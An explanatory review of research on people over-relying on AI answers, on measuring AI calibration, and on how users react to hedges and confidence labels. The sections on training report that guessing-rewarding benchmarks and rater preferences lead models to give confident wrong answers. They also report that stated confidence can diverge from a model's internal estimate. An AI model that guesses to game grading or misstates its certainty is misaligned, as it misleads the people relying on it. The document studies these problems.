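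The last proposed cause is that people stop checking out of habit after a system gives them many right answers. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving each student four conversations with an AI that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, followed by a fifth in which it always disagreed with the student. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after every conversation. They sided with the AI in the fifth conversation 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students weren't told the right answers, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

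So a good record added little, because students trusted the AI from the start and lowered their trust only when they learned that it had been wrong. A third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, found the same pattern. With feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded students 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

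The students' high initial trust could still be a habit, since many of them had probably used chatbots for a year or more before they took part, and five short conversations aren't enough to find out. But the experiment does show that people can over-rely on a system before they have seen it do a task well. In many jobs, workers who accept a wrong answer find out months later or never, so their conditions are closer to those of the second experiment than the first.

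### Who is more likely to accept a wrong answer

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the average participant's odds of following it, which would raise an 80% chance to roughly 93%. A participant one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the average participant's odds, which would lower an 80% chance to roughly 48%. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also less affected, and Jones and colleagues found that such people resisted persuasion best.

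Two details weaken these results. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Fluid intelligence predicted who followed the advice when the researchers combined all three experiments, but not in the second experiment alone.

Self-confidence probably protects people from accepting wrong AI answers when it is justified, but makes them less accurate when it isn't. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and others, in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking and people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Koch also cites an experiment with 249 people by Gaole He and others, in which participants who overestimated their competence rejected AI advice that they should have taken.

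### When people rely too little

People use a system less after seeing it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and each success paid 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one failure, 24 cents among those who had seen three and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

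The first group seems to have been too cautious. A try at winning $0.50 is worth 45 cents to someone who expects a 90% chance of success, 35 cents at 70% and 25 cents at 50%. People who saw the worst tool therefore bid close to its value, while people who saw the best one bid 18 cents too little. They may have disliked the risk or doubted that they could write a good request, which they had to do themselves. Even so, bids rose less with the tool's demonstrated success rate than the value of a try did.

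Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to deter people more than errors on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at something easy seems less predictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complicated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore responded to how often the tool failed, but not clearly to which type of diagram it failed on, which they would need to know to decide when to use it.

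Under-reliance was also common in the two-step experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. People ignored a lot of good advice in those experiments, yet accepted a lot of bad advice in others.

The work by Jones and colleagues suggests two reasons. One is how sure people are at the start. In the first two experiments, students' average confidence in their first answer was just over 20%, and the AI won most of the final arguments. In the third, their average confidence was 95%, and the AI won 29%. The other reason is the form of the advice. Many two-step experiments show a bare recommendation, like the one-line message that persuaded 17% of students, while a chatbot gives reasons and answers objections. If this is right, over-reliance will be worst when people with no firm opinion ask a chatbot that can explain its answers, which is how people often use chatbots.

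### Is "cognitive surrender" something new?

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for the pattern in their data, in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from two older ideas, cognitive offloading and automation bias. In cognitive offloading, a person hands a specific task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Nave says that with a calculator "human reasoning stays in charge" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Shaw and Nave describe automation bias as particular errors of omission or commission, whereas surrender is a broader habit of letting the system do the reasoning.

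*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, gives a reason to distinguish handing over a calculation from handing over the reasoning. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made narrow mathematical tasks much faster without the loss of retained knowledge that the study found with generative AI. If the two kinds of delegation were the same, we would expect similar effects on learning.

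Other researchers distinguish less sharply between offloading and surrender. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) treats over-reliance, automation bias and offloading as closely connected, and *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, puts offloading and surrender on one spectrum. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), one of whom helped develop the concept of offloading, use that term even when students hand their practice to AI, which they expect to harm skill learning. In their view, explaining this harm doesn't require a new concept, because people learn skills by practising and offloading can remove the practice. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with help from an AI system, objects that Shaw and Nave don't explain precisely enough how surrender happens.

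The sceptics' best argument concerns how Shaw and Nave count surrender. When a participant opened the chat and got a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and overriding it with the right answer as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender, 19.7% were offloading, and in the remaining 7.1% the participant rejected the advice but still got the question wrong. But this method would count someone as surrendering if they thought hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle, made the usual mistake and then got the same answer from the chatbot. It would also count someone as offloading if they ignored the chatbot and solved the puzzle alone, even though they hadn't handed any of the thinking over to it.

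The experiments are therefore good evidence of over-reliance but weaker evidence of how much people were thinking. Mosier and Skitka's original description of automation bias would cover most of the behaviour. The new term may still be useful for cases where a person can no longer say which parts of an argument are their own, which is very unlikely to happen with a fire alarm. To show that this is a separate phenomenon, researchers would need to measure people's thinking, for example by asking them to defend an answer they have accepted.

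### How planted errors affect the evidence

The main objection to this research is that its chatbots were wrong far too often. About half of the advice was wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Almost all of it was wrong in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, who chose both the questions and the model to produce wrong advice. When they tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

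The objection is correct about the frequency of harm. Suppose people follow 80% of the wrong answers they get. If a chatbot is wrong half the time, they will accept 40 wrong answers in every 100 consultations, but if it is wrong 2% of the time, they will accept fewer than two. Shaw and Nave's figures imply that their chatbot was a net benefit. Participants were correct 71.0% of the time when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. They would therefore do better with the chatbot as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. It was right about half the time, and they averaged about 51%.

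Planting errors gives researchers enough wrong answers to estimate how often people accept them. If the chatbot in the first experiment had been wrong on 1% of questions, its 238 users would have faced about 17 questions it got wrong and opened the chat for about nine of them, which is too few to estimate an acceptance rate reliably.

It is harder to know whether people would accept errors at the same rate from a system that is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues list as an open question about their own results. People might accept a larger share of its errors, because they would seldom see a reason to check and, as Fok and Weld argue, following it may be the best policy. The type of error also matters. Shaw and Nave used the most tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, which is probably harder to reject than a random error. But modern systems tend to fail on difficult or obscure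 questions, where users know least and are least likely to notice a mistake.

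## Can an AI system say how sure it is?

An AI system can attach a confidence level to each answer, and with the best 2026 models these levels help separate right answers from wrong ones. They are less dependable as literal percentages. Across 87 open mathematics problems, one leading model put its chance of solving each at 62% on average, but it solved 10% of them.

If the contract summary had marked its notice period as doubtful, the manager would have had a reason to open the contract. Such a mark can help only if wrong figures are more likely to be marked than right ones.

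### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a calibrated system gives 80% confidence to a large number of answers, about 80% of them are right. Suppose an AI system extracts 100 terms from a company's contracts and gives each one of three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
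| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The system is overconfident at every level. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the gaps into one number by averaging them, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Here that is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07, so stated confidence is off by seven percentage points on average.

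The Brier score works on single answers. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The three groups add 5.55, 6.60 and 2.60, and dividing the total by 100 gives 0.1475. Lower is better for both measures.

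The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning a system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really assigns to being right. ECE doesn't have this property, and it also depends on how researchers group the answers. If half the answers in a group have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 80% confidence and 90% accuracy, the errors cancel and the group looks perfectly calibrated.

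### Why calibration is not enough

Now suppose the system gives 80% confidence to all 100 answers and gets 80 right. Its ECE is zero, which is better than before, but the confidence scores don't help the manager decide which of the 100 terms to check.

With the three levels, a manager who has time to check 40 terms can find 14 of the 20 errors by checking those marked 80% and 60%. With the constant score, the manager can only pick 40 at random and will find about eight. The Brier score reflects some of this difference, at 0.16 for the constant score and 0.1475 for the three levels.

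Researchers also measure the ranking directly with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A system that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, a perfect ranking gets 1, and the three-level system gets 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system can do well on it and still be badly overconfident.

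### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. These probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score.

In an experiment on medical questions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) calculated an uncertainty score for each word from the probabilities of its tokens. They averaged the logarithms of those probabilities, converted the average back to a probability and subtracted it from 1. A word with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets an uncertainty of 0.29. Multiplying the three probabilities instead would give 0.36, or an uncertainty of 0.64, and long words would look doubtful just because they have more tokens.

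This method needs almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But many companies don't release them for their leading models. The probabilities also depend on wording, not just facts. A model may give "90 days" and "ninety days" middling probabilities even if it gives almost no probability to any other notice period. If the model has already written three sentences of reasoning that lead to 30 days, "30" will probably get a high probability as the next token whether or not the reasoning was sound.

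### Asking the model

A user or developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure". This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, so most comparisons between companies' models use it.

The confidence number a model states is itself generated text, and it may have little to do with the model's internal state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was right, which the researchers could read along one direction in that activity. The models' stated confidence lay along a different direction, and the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers adjusted the models' activity so that stated confidence followed the internal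 estimate, calibration error fell substantially. So part of the problem is how models report their confidence, and better reporting could fix that part. This fix requires access to the model's internals, which the model's developer has but its customers usually don't.

Stated confidence can also cluster at a few values. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers also caution that a stated probability may partly reflect how they worded the request.

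### Agreement among repeated samples

Most models give somewhat different answers when asked the same question again, so the share of answers that agree can serve as a confidence score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Each answer looked definite, but because no two agreed, the confidence score would have been low, correctly indicating that the model was guessing.

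With free text, a program has to decide which answers agree. Suppose ten requests for the notice period produce "90 days" four times, "ninety days" twice, "a 90-day period" once, "30 days" twice and "60 days" once. Semantic entropy, a method that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning and then measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form, if $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

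$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

When the answers are grouped by meaning, the groups' shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.47 and make the model look much less certain than it is. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0.

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them usually requires another language model. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1. At least five of the ten answers must have been the same, so a score based on agreement would have given a wrong answer at least 50%.

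### Confidence in what?

For all three methods, someone has to decide what the score covers. A long answer can mix well-supported statements with doubtful ones (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *U-Lens*), and a single score for the whole answer hides this.

Suppose a summary covers forty clauses, and each has a 98% chance of being summarized correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is right is only about 45%. Both percentages are correct, but a manager who sees only the first could sign without checking, and one who sees only the second could throw away a good summary. Neither figure identifies which clauses to check, so the system has to score each clause separately.

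Token probabilities score single words, but a reader may not need to know that "30" scored high and "approximately" scored low. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore also asked a model to split its answer into reasoning steps and score each one. They note that current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers at any level of detail.

### How training produces confident errors

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and at this stage its token probabilities tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model's high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would improve its score on the training objective, and training makes adjustments of this kind.

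Good calibration at this stage doesn't prevent false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but a model that imitates documents is unlikely to do so, because documents that mention a birthday mostly state the date.

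Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and calibration often gets worse. In OpenAI's 2023 tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards, and less well calibrated afterwards. GPT-4 is old, but the two likely causes of the decline still apply.

One reason AI systems leave out doubt is that people who rate answers prefer assured ones. Many developers use such ratings to train models to produce answers that score well. If raters prefer "The notice period is 90 days" to "It is probably 90 days, but check clause 14", the model learns to leave out the doubt, even when the period isn't 90 days. Kaitlyn Zhou and others found in 2024 that raters' choices in datasets for this kind of training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

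The other cause is grading that counts answers only as right or wrong. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content.

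Under such grading, a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is unsure. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything, got more than three quarters wrong, and still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

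The theory explains convincingly which behaviour the benchmarks reward. It is harder to establish how much of a given model's overconfidence comes from the benchmarks, because that depends on how much its developer trained it to score well on them.

### A scoring rule that rewards abstaining

Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question should state a confidence threshold $t$ along with the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

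$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which doesn't match its formula and would put the break-even point at 67%.) An answer that is 90% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. At 75%, the expected score is 0. At 60% it is −0.6, so abstaining is better.

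The 100 contract terms show how this changes the best policy:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Right-or-wrong grading | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Answer when stated confidence is above 75% | 75 | 15 | 75 | 30 |
| Answer when real accuracy is above 75% | 54 | 6 | 54 | 36 |

A system scores best under right-or-wrong grading by answering everything, but under the new rule it scores best by answering only the 60 terms it marked 95%. If it relied on its own percentages, it would also answer the 30 terms it marked 80%. Only 70% of those answers are right, so its overconfidence would lose it six points. The rule therefore rewards calibration as well as caution.

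Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold because any fixed penalty would suit some uses and not others. A wrong notice period can do far more harm than a wrong postcode, and no benchmark can reflect every user's losses. Stating the threshold lets a developer train one model to adapt to different users' needs, and testers can vary $t$ to see whether it does. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because they think adding a few special tests for false statements would change little while the most prominent rankings still reward guessing.

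### How well calibrated are 2026 models?

The best models in ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, were about as well calibrated as a careful person. Its 200 questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models stated a probability with each answer. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

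| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Guessing and stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better, and Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore get much less reliable confidence scores, even if it stays with the same supplier.

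The human volunteer and the best models had similar scores, but the volunteer gained more from judging which answers were right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right about 70% of the time and would have scored about 0.21 by stating 70% every time. One volunteer is too few to show how people in general would do, and all of these models now have successors.

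Models are much worse at predicting whether they can solve a hard problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each a probability, then worked on them for about three weeks. It solved nine of the 87 that remained after the researchers removed problems that were already solved or had faulty statements. The proofs were checked in the formal language Lean.

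| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351; lower is better for both. Stating 50% for every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and stating 10% would have given about 0.09. The model often treated a promising simplification of a problem as nearly a full proof.

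Its ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, or 24%, compared with 7% of the rest. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17, but should not expect 13 or more correct solutions.

The selection of problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model chose those it considered promising, and any such list will include many whose chances it overestimated. The AUROC is also uncertain, with only nine successes. Predicting whether it will solve a problem is harder for a model than judging an answer it has already written, so these results are weak evidence about its confidence in contract summaries.

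How often models decline to answer varies by company, and a refusal doesn't always indicate doubt. In ConfidenceBench, Claude and Gemini 3 models almost never declined and stated low confidence instead. Refusals came mainly from OpenAI's models and the older Gemini 2.5 models, mostly on questions about words in books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted every refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favored models that refuse hard questions. They also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer questions that have no answer.

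### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents cover uncertainty. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and organised it around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". An earlier revision, in August, had added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

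The previous year's edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treated the subject more as a matter of safety, listing "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to be open about its confidence and reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue.

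Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which can differ from how they behave after training. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

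## What do people do with confidence signals?

People usually trust an AI answer less when the system expresses doubt, but their decisions often don't become more accurate. Even a signal that correctly flags wrong answers helps only if the reader understands it and can act on it. When a system gives no explicit signal, people guess its confidence from the length, tone and friendliness of its text, which are poor guides to accuracy.

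### What readers infer from an explanation

A model's token probabilities contain useful information about which of its answers are wrong, but little of it reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information is lost, in the study of 301 people that Koch reviews. In the first part, 122 people each saw 40 questions with an AI system's answer and explanation but no confidence score, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school physics, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

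The researchers then calculated AUROC for the models' internal confidence and for the readers' estimates. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

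Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is one cause, since people prefer long and detailed explanations. They also conjecture that once a model has produced an answer, it writes the text that best fits that answer, so the explanation sounds confident even if the answer was only slightly more likely than the alternatives. All three models are several generations old, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

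In the second part, another 179 people saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence rose with each more confident opening. It also rose with the length of the explanation, the effect Koch describes, but AUROC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with none.

The phrases in this experiment were unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest phrasing, the researchers analyzed only the ratings where the phrase happened to match that confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But no participant had used a system whose phrases were dependable. People who had might have learned to give the phrases more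 weight, so this analysis could understate the benefit.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even in the matched subset. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Much of this is because each question had four options. If the AI's answer has a 39% chance of being right, the other three share the remaining 61%, or about 20% each, so someone who realises the answer is doubtful but knows nothing about the subject should still keep it.

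### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim, and small differences in its wording can matter a lot. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people saw hedges in a simulated trivia task and decided whether to rely on the answer.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
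| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"I'm pretty sure" did worse than "I would answer", which makes no claim about certainty. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so this difference could be due to chance. The difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be chance.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on a more realistic task. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, with small edits, and half of them were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first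 person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

| | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges produced a statistically clear change from the version without hedges. The direct comparison between first-person and impersonal hedges was inconclusive for both agreement and accuracy, so the evidence only suggests that impersonal hedges have a weaker effect.

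Participants' explanations may explain the difference. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group pointed to limits of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question (52% versus 41%). Readers who think the system is limited have reason to doubt all its answers, not just its answer to one hard question.

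The results for individual answers fit this explanation. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw hedges. When a wrong answer had a hedge, the figures were 52% for first-person hedges and 48% for impersonal ones. Much of the first-person advantage may therefore have come from a general suspicion of the system. That suspicion helped because half of the answers were wrong, and it would do more harm with a more accurate system.

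Hedges also led people to check other sources more often. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web on 34% of the questions with a hedge and 23% of those without one. But people who had no AI searched on 93% of questions and did best. They were right on 65% of the questions the AI got wrong, so hedging recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong answers.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, intention to use it averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A company that sells such a system therefore has a commercial reason to make it hedge less than its users need.

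Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* bases its recommendation of first-person hedges on this experiment, most of whose authors worked at Microsoft. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

### Doubt about the answer, the step or the word

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show the reader which part is doubtful. More detailed signals could direct attention there, but they had some unwelcome effects in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

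The 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got half of them wrong. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single percentage with a red bar, and a third saw a diagram in which arguments for and against the main claim each had a score. The fourth saw the text with doubtful words in red, with darker shades for more doubtful words.

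| Uncertainty shown for | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Highlighting words in red made people agree with the AI more. Villavicencio and colleagues think that when only a few words are red, the rest of the text looks as if it has been checked, which reassures readers. But the highlighting mostly reflects how predictable each word was. The experiment didn't test this explanation. In their comments, some participants called the highlighting an "attention guide" and others called it "visual noise".

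Agreement with the AI rose by about 6 percentage points both when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). There were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the same increase in agreement would have raised accuracy by almost 5 points, as extra agreement did in the used-car experiment, even though people's judgement was no better.

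The step-by-step diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information, and were less likely to open links. They seem to have treated studying the diagram as a way of checking the answer. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. But the model had produced the answer, the arguments and the scores, so the diagram gave no independent evidence. The layout alone could have reduced checking, since only this group saw the answer as a set of arguments.

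The diagram did help people choose what to check. Those who saw it searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People who saw red words or no uncertainty information showed no clear difference. Those who saw a single percentage also reported searching more often when the AI was wrong.

Better-directed checking still didn't make participants more accurate, and the differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence scores were too high and the questions too hard for lay people to answer by searching. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very sure of the results, but got only half the questions right.

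A warning adds less for people who already expect errors, and Villavicencio's participants were also sceptical to begin with. Without any signal, they agreed with the AI 67% of the time, whereas Kim's participants agreed 81% of the time on similar questions with the same share of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues collected their data in September 2023, and people have since had more experience of chatbots making mistakes. Villavicencio's participants were also mostly graduates.

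Readers can doubt whether two statements agree, as well as doubting a single word, a reasoning step or a whole answer. Before designing the U-Lens system, Mei and colleagues asked 12 daily users of AI to mark whatever seemed doubtful in long answers. Participants marked single dates, sentences, entire passages and pairs of statements that seemed to conflict. One participant asked how astronomers could have observed something in 1054 if they first detected it in 1968. A display that scores each word separately could leave both dates unmarked.

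### What "85% confident" means to people

Even an accurate confidence percentage is of little use if readers misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they interpreted these percentages in several incompatible ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

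Suppose an AI system labels its summary of a forty-clause contract "85% confident". If 85% is the chance that the whole summary is right, a manager should expect an error in about one such summary in seven. If it is the share of clauses summarized correctly, about six clauses in this summary are wrong. In either case, a manager who thinks the system has already verified everything will sign the contract.

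Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Knowing that a chatbot lacked confidence was important to 79% of them for medical advice and to 77% for legal matters. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked answers. They were much more likely to look for further information online or review the chatbot's sources.

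In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or seriously wrong; the wrong starting dose, for example, was five times the right one. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had sources, a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

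People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount (3.77 against 3.62). The indicator therefore influenced people's judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither influenced it much. Even with a low-confidence indicator, the average rating was closer to "accurate" than to "inaccurate".

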